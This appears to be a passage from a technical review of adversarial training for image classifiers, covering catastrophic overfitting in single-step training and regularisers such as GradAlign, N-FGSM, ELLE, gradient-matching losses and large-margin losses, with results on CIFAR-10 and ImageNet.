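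The example network illustrates how training can allow the collapse. FGSM always moves the input from 0 to 1, where the left-hand unit is off. The loss there doesn't depend on that unit's coefficient, so FGSM training on this example does nothing to stop the coefficient from growing.

In the ResNet-18 run, the alignment was 0.85 at initialisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that, in the limit of many filters and image patches, a randomly initialised network with a single convolutional layer has an alignment of at least 0.5, and close to 1 when ε is small compared with the size of a patch. FGSM is therefore fairly accurate early in training, and it fails only after the network has learned weights that make its gradients inconsistent.

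### What the random step contributes

Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed a remedy that requires little extra computation. Their version of FGSM starts from a random point in the perturbation region, takes a step of 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient and clips the result back into the region. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this raises the largest radius at which training succeeds on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the accuracy under PGD is again 0%.

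Ordinary FGSM perturbations lie at the corners of the box, since every coordinate moves by the full ε. Wong et al. suggested that the random step helps by adding perturbations from the interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can become robust without training on interior points.

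They proposed instead that the random step helps because it makes the perturbations shorter. With a step size α, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

For α = 1.25ε this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. A linear approximation tends to be more accurate over a shorter distance, so FGSM should be more reliable too. If the shorter distance is the whole benefit, ordinary FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well, and it did. With early stopping, which ends training before the collapse, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random-step version and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. However, with a shorter step the network trains only on perturbations smaller than those it will face.

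### A collapse in a network with four filters

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four 3 × 3 filters, ReLUs and a linear output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6, with the same simultaneous drop in PGD accuracy and alignment.

By then one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. On a clean image, its outputs were mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs behind it were off. Adding a little random noise to the image switched nearly half of them on. These units contributed to the gradient at the noisy image but not at the clean one, which drove the cosine between the two gradients towards zero. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about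 its value before the collapse.

The filter and its outgoing weights kept growing until the end of training, while the other three filters did not. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse, so they used a penalty on the whole network.

### Accuracy and cost of GradAlign

The comparison below uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, averaged over five training runs.

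| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random step | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower because it requires double backpropagation. This slowdown is hard to justify at 8/255, because two-step PGD is slightly more accurate than FGSM with GradAlign on both clean and attacked images and needs only one more gradient per image than FGSM.

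GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where FGSM collapses with or without the random step. Two-step PGD also becomes unreliable there, averaging 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign to two-step PGD raised the average to 29.80% and cut the standard deviation to 0.42 points. Adding the penalty did not help at 8/255, where two-step PGD does not collapse.

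Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, but GradAlign kept its advantage. FGSM with GradAlign fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, and the random-step network fell to 42.80% at 8/255. The two drops at 8/255 were similar, so gradient masking does not seem to explain the advantage. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty also prevented the collapse, but accuracy fell further short of multi-step training. At ε = 12/255, GradAlign reached 24.04% and ten-step PGD training reached 38.32%, while always guessing the most common digit gives 18.5%.

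Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with other gradient penalties. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.69% with the squared gradient norm, 47.25% with CURE and 47.58% with GradAlign. The differences were larger at 16/255, where robust accuracy was 13.64% with the squared gradient norm, which varied widely between runs, 25.38% with CURE and 28.88% with GradAlign. CURE had higher clean accuracy than GradAlign at that radius, 62.39% against 58.46%. At moderate radii, almost any penalty that stabilises the gradient seems to prevent the collapse, and GradAlign's invariance to gradient size is not essential.

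On ImageNet, FGSM training without any penalty did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than one point, from 42.1% to 41.4% at 2/255 and from 30.6% to 30.5% at 4/255. At 6/255, plain FGSM reached 20.6% and FGSM with GradAlign 20.3%, while the random-step version collapsed to 0.1%. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reported the reverse at the same radius, with plain FGSM collapsing to 0.08% and the random-step version reaching 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had cautioned that ImageNet training took too much computation to repeat over several random seeds. Single runs near the radius where the collapse begins may therefore be weak evidence of which method is less likely to collapse.

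### Noise without a penalty

The random-step method treats noise as part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step have to share a budget of ε. If the random starting point is far from x, clipping can remove much of the gradient step and leave a perturbation close to random noise. de Jorge and colleagues instead treat the noise as data augmentation, a change to the training image that happens before the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, draws η uniformly from the larger box [−2ε, 2ε]^d and takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image:

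x_N-FGSM = x + η + ε sign(∇L(x + η)).

The method does not clip the result, so a coordinate can move up to 3ε from its original value. It needs no penalty and takes the same compute as FGSM training, about a third as much as GradAlign.

De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with other single-step methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN. N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy and avoided the collapse on all three. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 10/255, where random-step FGSM fails, N-FGSM reached 41.56% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Adding a penalty on how much the logits change under random noise raised this to 44.97%.

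The amount of noise has to suit the step size. At ε = 8/255, with noise of up to ε per coordinate, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but with a step of 1.5ε it collapsed to zero. Robust accuracy also fell to zero with larger FGSM steps and no noise. Noise without a gradient step gave no significant robustness to larger attacks.

These results contradict part of the explanation for the random step, because they show that shorter perturbations cannot be the general reason why noise helps. If the signs of the gradient do not depend on the noise, the root-mean-square change per coordinate is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or about 1.53ε, in N-FGSM, compared with 0.89ε in the random-step method and ε in plain FGSM. Yet N-FGSM is the most stable of the three. De Jorge and colleagues do find support for the role of linearity. The loss surface around an image looked smooth after N-FGSM training, much as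 it did after GradAlign training, while FGSM and the random-step method produced distorted surfaces. Strong noise seems to regularise the loss without an explicit penalty.

In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that N-FGSM still collapsed on CIFAR-100 at radii above 18/255. It also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at large radii and on SVHN at 8/255 when trained for 200 epochs instead of 30. They call it delayed catastrophic overfitting when a method works at one radius or training length but fails at a larger one. A successful short run at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents catastrophic overfitting.

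### Testing linearity at three points

The penalty that Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose, Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement (ELLE), needs only values of the loss. A function is linear on a region if its value at any mixture of two points is the same mixture of its values at those points. ELLE checks this at random. For each training image, it draws two points x_a and x_b uniformly from the perturbation region and a number α between 0 and 1, forms the mixture x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, and computes

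E = [L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b)]².

Training minimises the FGSM loss plus λE. Because E contains no input gradients, ordinary backpropagation is enough. The penalty requires three extra forward passes per image, which use more memory.

For a smooth loss, the difference inside the brackets is approximately −α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative of the loss along x_a − x_b. ELLE therefore penalises curvature, as CURE does, but along random lines through the region instead of along the FGSM direction. On a ReLU network, it penalises the kinks between the sampled points. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used ELLE's error to compare their ImageNet classifiers, and the large improvement in linearity they reported for the gradient-norm penalty is a reduction in this error.

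On the example network, x_a = −1, x_b = 1 and α = 1/2 give x_c = 0. The loss is 0.474 at x_a and 0.313 at x_b, an average of 0.394, and it is 0.127 at x_c. The penalty is the squared difference between that average and the loss at x_c, which is 0.071. Raising the coefficient from 4 to 40 increases the loss at x_a to about 17.5 and the penalty to 77, but does not change the GradAlign penalty. If x_a = 0 and x_b = 1, no kink lies between them and the penalty is only 0.0003.

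Values of such different sizes can make the coefficient hard to choose. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, warns that too large a coefficient on ELLE can make the network's weights overflow, and uses λ = 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also propose an adaptive version, ELLE-A, that applies the penalty mainly when the collapse looks likely. The coefficient starts at zero, jumps to its maximum whenever E exceeds the average of its past values by more than two standard deviations, and then decays.

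In their experiments on CIFAR-10, training took 5.06 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.29 minutes with ELLE and 15.89 minutes with GradAlign. The accuracies under AutoAttack were close:

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
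| PGD, ten steps | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

GradAlign's clean accuracy at 16/255 varied by 15 points between runs, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that they could not find settings that let it match ELLE-A at large radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, with their own tuning, had measured 20.56% for GradAlign under AutoAttack at 16/255, higher than every single-step result in this table. The evidence that ELLE is faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Both penalties remain well below ten-step PGD at 16/255.

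ELLE did not collapse on the 200-epoch schedule. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, ELLE's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 39.41% at a radius of 8/255, 18.82% at 16/255 and 14.25% at 26/255, compared with 41.86%, 13.75% and 0.00% for N-FGSM. N-FGSM is therefore the better choice at 8/255, where it works without an added penalty. A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet. At 2/255, ELLE-A was slightly less robust than plain FGSM, with 41.49% against 42.61%. At 8/255, FGSM fell to 5.23%, while ELLE-A reached 12.40%, N-FGSM 13.32% and the combination of ELLE-A and N-FGSM 14.58%.

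### Whether lost linearity causes the collapse

Alignment and PGD accuracy fall together, but this does not show that one causes the other. After the collapse, FGSM rarely fools the network, while PGD almost always does. If the gradient had a constant direction throughout the region, FGSM would find the worst point and PGD could do no better. A large difference between the two attacks therefore implies that the loss has become nonlinear, whatever caused the collapse.

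Experiments that intervene on linearity are more informative. GradAlign, CURE and ELLE all constrain how the loss changes within the region, and each prevents the collapse at 8/255 with a suitable coefficient. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) concludes that local nonlinearity is the intrinsic cause, and that regularisation and better starting points for the attack both work by reducing its effect. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes more narrowly, from experiments on a simple network, that high linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. This fits the runs of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, in which plain FGSM training had about ten times the linearity error of ELLE during the first 15 epochs but had not yet collapsed.

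Other measures change along with linearity, so it is hard to isolate the cause by observation. De Palma and colleagues computed a certified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different strengths. As the perturbation radius grew, the certified loss rose for N-FGSM, which is prone to collapse at large radii, and fell for PGD with five or ten steps. They also found that training on certified losses can prevent the collapse.

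None of this explains why training would make the loss nonlinear. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the cause in the data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, using one distinct pattern for each class. Each pattern raised or lowered every pixel value by β. The patterns make the classes easy to tell apart, but an attacker with a radius of at least β can remove them entirely.

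Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then trained networks with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, radii at which training on the original images does not collapse. When β was much smaller than ε, the patterns made little difference to robustness. When β was much larger, robustness was high, because the attacker could not hide the pattern and the network could rely on it. When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. They reproduced the effect on other datasets, with a larger network, and with perturbations measured in Euclidean length.

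The test of what the networks had learned used β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, on images with the right pattern, no pattern or another class's pattern. The network from ordinary training relied on the patterns alone and was almost always wrong when the pattern belonged to another class. The PGD network used both the pattern and the original image, and it stayed robust. The FGSM network also used both until about epoch 8. Then it lost its robustness, its accuracy on images without the right pattern dropped, and it behaved like the network from ordinary training.

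Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues interpret the collapse as a learning shortcut in which the network reaches high accuracy with easy features that an attacker can exploit, instead of learning complex robust ones. This is compatible with the evidence on linearity. Relying on an easy but fragile feature would normally raise the loss on attacked images, but the training loss can stay low if the loss becomes so nonlinear that FGSM no longer finds damaging perturbations. A linearity penalty prevents this shortcut, and a multi-step attack makes it much harder to learn.

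*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) also describes the collapse as dependence on a shortcut, and finds most of the change in the network's early layers, which become distorted sooner and more severely than the later ones. This is more specific than Andriushchenko and Flammarion could be about deep networks, though it does not identify individual filters.

The experiments with injected patterns show that a feature of the data can trigger the collapse, but not that the same mechanism operates in unmodified images at 8/255. Testing this directly would require separating the robust features of natural images from the fragile ones, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider as hard as solving adversarial robustness itself. The injected patterns were also not sufficient on their own, since PGD training on the same modified images did not collapse. In these experiments, the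 collapse required both the patterns and an attack weak enough for the network to evade.

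## Penalties that match gradients to a target

Papers use the term "gradient alignment" for two kinds of loss. GradAlign compares a network's gradient at an image with its gradients at random points around that image. Other losses compare the gradient at an image with an outside target, such as a natural image or the gradient of a network that is already robust.

The idea comes from how the input gradients of adversarially trained classifiers look. An input gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. For an ordinary classifier the picture looks like noise, but for an adversarially trained one it loosely resembles the input image, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier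 robust by averaging its predictions over random noise. Robust classifiers may therefore have such gradients however they were made robust.

Training for aligned gradients relies on the converse, that a network with such gradients becomes robust. A theorem by Etmann and colleagues, which Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) cite in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, does not establish this. Let g be the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits, and let the linearised robustness ρ(x) be that gap divided by the Euclidean length of g. Then, for a positive constant C,

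ρ(x) ≤ |x · g|/‖g‖₂ + C/‖g‖₂.

The first term measures how well the gradient aligns with the image. It is part of an upper bound on robustness, so a well-aligned network can still be fragile. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −1) and x = (1, 1), the alignment is 2/√10, or 0.63, for any bias b. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is also 0.63 when b = 0, but only 0.03 when b = −1.9.

### Gradients that resemble images

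Chan and his co-authors tested the converse by experiment. Their method, JARN, borrows the discriminator from generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In JARN, the classifier's input gradient J(x) = ∇L(x), which they call the Jacobian, takes the place of the generated image. A small adaptor network A maps gradient values into the range of pixel values. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is a real image, the added loss is the average over training images of

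L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(A(J(x)))).

Each training step has three parts:

1. Add uniform noise of up to ε to every pixel, then compute the classification loss and its input gradient.
2. Pass the gradient through the adaptor, and evaluate the discriminator on the image and on the adapted gradient.
3. Update the classifier to lower L + λL_adv and the adaptor to lower L_adv. Every 10 or 20 steps, update the discriminator to raise L_adv.

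Chan and colleagues prove that L_adv reaches its minimum when every adapted gradient equals the image it was computed from. However, their proof only requires the adapted gradients, taken together, to have the same distribution as the images, so a gradient that looked like a different training image would satisfy it equally well. The adaptor can also compensate for a change in the gradient's length.

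The results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 were as follows:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| FGSM | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN with FGSM | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

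JARN alone has 15.5% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, roughly double what random noise gives. Its accuracy is still falling steeply at 20 steps, so its true robust accuracy is probably lower. To look for gradient masking, Chan and colleagues also attacked it with perturbations made on a differently initialised copy. Accuracy under that attack was 17.4%, so the direct attack was slightly stronger.

JARN worked better when combined with FGSM training. FGSM training alone ended in catastrophic overfitting, while the combination gave slightly better robustness than seven-step PGD training and took 294 seconds per epoch, compared with 704 for PGD. The loss surface was also much smoother than after FGSM training alone. GradAlign and CURE stabilise FGSM training without any target image, so smoothness may explain more of this gain than the gradients' resemblance to an image does.

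None of these tests used AutoAttack, which appeared a few months later. With it, Croce and Hein measured 9.92% robust accuracy for JEM-10, a randomised defence whose original paper had reported 47.6%.

### Gradients copied from a robust network

A robust network can supply a more specific target than an image. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) train a student to reproduce the input gradients of an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), minimises

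L + λ_adv L_adv + λ_diff ‖J_S(x) − J_T(x)‖₂²,

where J_S and J_T are the student's and teacher's gradients on the same image. The discriminator now has to tell these two kinds of gradient apart.

The teacher may come from a different task. IGAM retrains the teacher's last layer on the new task, then freezes the whole network. In each training step after that, it computes both networks' gradients on an unperturbed image, updates the student to lower the combined loss, and updates the discriminator to raise L_adv. If the two networks take images of different sizes, IGAM resizes, crops or pads the image for the teacher. These operations are linear, so the teacher's gradient can pass back through them to the original pixels.

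With a teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the best CIFAR-10 student had 43.0% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 347 seconds instead of 815, not counting the time spent adversarially training the teacher.

Other IGAM results are less reliable. The accuracy of one variant, which enlarged the images with a learned filter, fell from 58.8% under 5 PGD steps to 18.7% under 100. The accuracy of a student with an MNIST teacher fell from 63.6% under 5 steps to 43.5% under 20, and Chan and colleagues report no attack on it with more steps. That teacher, with its last layer retrained for longer, had 0.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps. Such a teacher has little robustness to transfer, so either the penalty helped the student in some other way or the attack was too weak.

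The squared difference, which matches the gradients entry by entry, contributed less than the discriminator. With a CIFAR-10 teacher and a CIFAR-100 student, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 21.7% with both terms. It fell to 16.0% without the squared difference and to 3.9% without the discriminator.

### Matching output differences

Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce a large teacher's outputs, and adversarial distillation does so on attacked images. In *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) started by extending ARD, an existing distillation method, with a direct penalty on the distance between the student's and teacher's gradients. On CIFAR-100, ARD alone reached 24.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the penalty, the best accuracy across 13 weights between 1 and 10,000 was 25.33%, and the largest weight lowered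 accuracy to 19.18%.

Their alternative, the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), never computes an input gradient for the penalty. Let f be a network's output vector and J the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ and f(x − δ) ≈ f(x) − Jδ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

f(x + δ) − f(x − δ) ≈ 2Jδ.

The output difference therefore measures the gradient along δ. IGDM compares this difference in the student S and the teacher T:

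L_IGDM = d(f_S(x + δ) − f_S(x − δ), f_T(x + δ) − f_T(x − δ)),

where d measures discrepancy. Lee and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and squared or absolute differences gave nearly the same results. Training minimises the ordinary distillation loss plus αL_IGDM. The perturbation δ is the one the distillation method's attack has already found, and it changes during training, so the penalty compares the gradients along many directions over time. Ordinary backpropagation is enough because the loss contains only outputs.

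The derivation assumes that both networks are nearly linear around x. For three adversarially trained teachers and random noise of size 8/255, the error of the linear approximation was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output. But IGDM uses adversarial perturbations, for which the error may be larger.

When linearity fails, matching output differences is not the same as matching gradients. If the student is the example network and the teacher has the score gap 2 − x, both have a gap of 2 and a slope of −1 at x = 0, so direct gradient matching gives zero loss. For δ = 1, the output difference is 1 − 3 = −2 for the teacher and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the student, so the squared discrepancy is 6.25. Raising the student's coefficient from 4 to 40 increases the discrepancy to about 420, while direct matching still gives zero.

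IGDM can also miss errors. A student with gaps of −4 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1 is wrong at both points, but its output difference is −2, the same as the teacher's. The distillation loss has to rule out such a student by matching the outputs themselves.

Lee and colleagues added IGDM to several distillation methods. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 student. The teachers reached 38.83% on CIFAR-100 and 56.94% on CIFAR-10.

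| Distillation method | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with IGDM | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77% | 28.79% | 49.49% | 50.20% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% | 29.78% | 52.13% | 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% | 30.32% | 52.79% | 54.02% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly in all six comparisons. With MobileNetV2, a smaller student, IGDM raised RSLAD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.18% to 29.32%. IGDM also makes a faster attack practical. AdaAD uses the large teacher to search for each perturbation, which takes 10.62 minutes per epoch. Attacking the student alone takes 2.26 minutes but lowers robust accuracy to 25.62%. Adding IGDM to this faster version raised robust accuracy to 29.34% and took 3.36 minutes per epoch.

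The gains under AutoAttack are good evidence that IGDM works, but less clear evidence that it works because it matches gradients. With AdaAD on CIFAR-100, IGDM raised the average cosine between student and teacher gradients from 0.567 to 0.643, and across methods a higher cosine went with higher robust accuracy. Direct matching with a weight of 1,000 brought the gradients almost as close in Euclidean distance as IGDM did with ARD (0.108 against 0.101), but robust accuracy was only 24.14%. The cosine had hardly changed, so agreement in direction may matter more than distance. Unlike direct matching, IGDM also compares outputs at two points away from x.

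The teacher's output difference matters. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with zero, so that the loss penalised any change in the student's output, robust accuracy with ARD reached only about 26%, and clean accuracy fell.

### Targets that need no robust teacher

A robust teacher cannot show that aligned gradients cause robustness, because its gradients come from adversarial training in the first place. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoid this circularity by training only on unperturbed images, with targets that no robust classifier produced. Their loss is

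L(x) + λ Σ_k [1 − cos(∇f_k(x), g_k(x))],

where f_k is the network's output for class k and g_k(x) is the target for its gradient. As in GradAlign, the cosine ignores the length of each gradient.

The simplest target is r_k − x, which points from the image towards a representative r_k of class k. The representative can be one arbitrary image of the class, the average of its images or the image nearest to x. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Such a model estimates the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image, with or without a class label. By Bayes' rule,

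∇ log p(k | x) = ∇ log p(x | k) − ∇ log p(x).

The left-hand side is the gradient an ideal classifier would have for class k, and the diffusion model supplies both terms on the right. Ganz and colleagues use a medium noise level. With little noise the two terms are almost identical, and with too much their difference has little to do with the image.

They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, using both a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and the usual maximum-norm radius:

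| Training | Clean | Euclidean, 0.5 | Maximum norm, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

This is the best evidence for the converse, since the networks saw no attacked images in training and the evaluation used a strong attack. The effect is much weaker in the maximum norm, which Ganz and colleagues attribute to the cosine being Euclidean. Networks trained with diffusion targets score almost 14 points below adversarial training there, and that baseline is weaker than the ten-step PGD training of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. At 16/255, the network trained with diffusion targets kept only 1.92%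 accuracy.

Aligned gradients helped more when training data were scarce. On STL, which has 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 74.79% clean accuracy and 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 54.90% and 28.30% for adversarial training. The penalty can also supplement adversarial training, and adding it to TRADES on a larger CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.54% to 45.78%. Computation grows with the number of classes because the penalty uses a separate input gradient for each, and on CIFAR-100 Ganz and colleagues used a random subset of ten classes per step.

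A single arbitrary image per class was enough for most of the Euclidean robustness, so the gradients do not seem to have to match accurately how a person would change the image. It may be enough for them to point roughly from one natural image towards another, because this suppresses sensitivity to changes not found in natural images.

### Robustness away from the data

A small experiment by Ganz and colleagues illustrates this possibility. They placed two classes of points along a straight line in the plane. A conventionally trained network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran close to the line, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero by moving points off the line. Training the network's gradients to point towards the nearest example of each class moved the boundary away from the line and raised accuracy under the same attack to 75.5%.

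Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop the idea for images. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At an image x, split a small random change u into a part along the surface and a part u_off perpendicular to it. A network is off-manifold robust if the ratio

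E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

is small, where E denotes the average over u. For very small Gaussian noise with variance σ² per coordinate, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f · u, and its average square is σ²‖∇f‖₂². The perpendicular part contributes σ²‖∇f_off‖₂², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface. The ratio is therefore ‖∇f_off‖₂²/‖∇f‖₂², which is small exactly when the gradient lies almost along the surface.

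This explains why robust training can produce gradients that look like images. A robustness penalty discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the classification loss still requires the network to respond to differences between natural images. The network should therefore remain sensitive mainly along the surface on which those images lie. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern after gradient-norm regularisation, randomised smoothing and PGD training, and it correlated with how closely the gradients resembled those of a generative model. They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie along a narrower set of directions, those that change the parts of the image relevant to the class. In a photograph of a cat, these directions would alter the cat and not the background.

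The equivalence supports the converse only to a limited extent. It concerns average changes under vanishingly small noise, while an attacker chooses the worst change at a finite radius. It also compares only directions. Multiplying the gradient by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged but, for the same score gap, divides the linearised distance to the boundary by 100.

None of these gradient-matching losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. JARN, IGAM and the loss of Ganz and colleagues use the gradient at one input, and IGDM uses outputs at only two more points, so all of them can miss an error elsewhere in the region.

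## Distance to the decision boundary as a loss

Gradient-matching losses constrain the direction of the gradient, and a network can satisfy them while its decision boundary lies very close to an image. Margin losses act on the distance to the boundary itself. The input-space margin of a correctly classified input x is the length of the shortest successful perturbation,

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with m(x + δ) ≤ 0,

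where m is the score gap. An input is robust at radius ε exactly when d(x) is greater than ε. A loss built on d(x) therefore doesn't commit training to one radius, whereas the worst-case loss is a different function for each ε.

Many papers use "margin" for both d(x) and the score gap, but either can change without the other. The score gap is a difference between logits and takes one forward pass to compute, while d(x), the input-space margin, is a length in pixel values and is as hard to compute exactly as verifying the network. Multiplying all logits by 10 makes the score gap ten times larger and leaves d(x) unchanged. Raising the left-hand coefficient of the example network from 4 to 40 leaves the score gap at x = 0 unchanged but halves d(x) there, from 1.125 to 0.5625.

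### The first-order estimate and the large-margin loss

If the score gap were linear, the distance to the boundary would be the gap divided by the rate at which an attacker can lower it:

d(x) ≈ m(x)/‖∇m(x)‖_q,

where the lq norm is again the dual norm. On the example network at x = 0, the estimate is 2/1 = 2.0. This is the correct distance to the boundary on the right, at x = 2. On the left, however, the gap is 4.5 + 4x, which reaches zero at x = −1.125. The true distance is therefore 1.125, and the estimate is 78% too high.

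Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, turn the estimate into a loss. For each wrong class i they compute

max(0, γ − (z_y(x) − z_i(x))/‖∇z_y(x) − ∇z_i(x)‖_q),

where γ is the distance they want, and take either the sum or the largest of these values. A correctly classified input adds to the loss only if its estimated distance is less than γ. For a misclassified input the quotient is negative, so the loss is γ plus the estimated distance back to the boundary. With a linear classifier and Euclidean distances, the method reduces to the support vector machine, a classical method that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. On the example network with γ = 1.5, the loss is zero, although the true distance falls 0.375 short of the target.

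Because the loss contains input gradients, minimising it exactly requires double backpropagation. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this by treating the denominator as a constant when they compute the weight update. On MNIST, the exact update gave almost the same accuracy but used much more memory. With the shortcut, training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

The shortcut of freezing the denominator favours larger weights, even though they bring no robustness. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −1) at x = (1, 1), multiplying the weights by 1 + t raises the gap from 2 to 2(1 + t) and the l1 norm from 4 to 4(1 + t), so the distance stays at 0.5. With the denominator frozen at 4, the formula gives 0.5(1 + t) instead. Larger weights also produce larger logits, which are a known cause of gradient masking. The hinge does not necessarily stop the weights from growing. For CIFAR-10,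 Elsayed and colleagues set γ to at least 5,000, while the estimated distance at the input averaged about 100 on the test set, so nearly every image kept contributing to the loss.

They also apply the loss inside the network, replacing x with the activations of a hidden layer. In their tests, networks with the loss at several layers did better than networks with it only at the input. But distances at a hidden layer have no fixed scale. As *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) points out, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant c multiplies the distances at that layer by c. In a ReLU network, dividing the next layer's weights by c restores the original outputs, so a hidden-layer margin can grow without changing the classifier.

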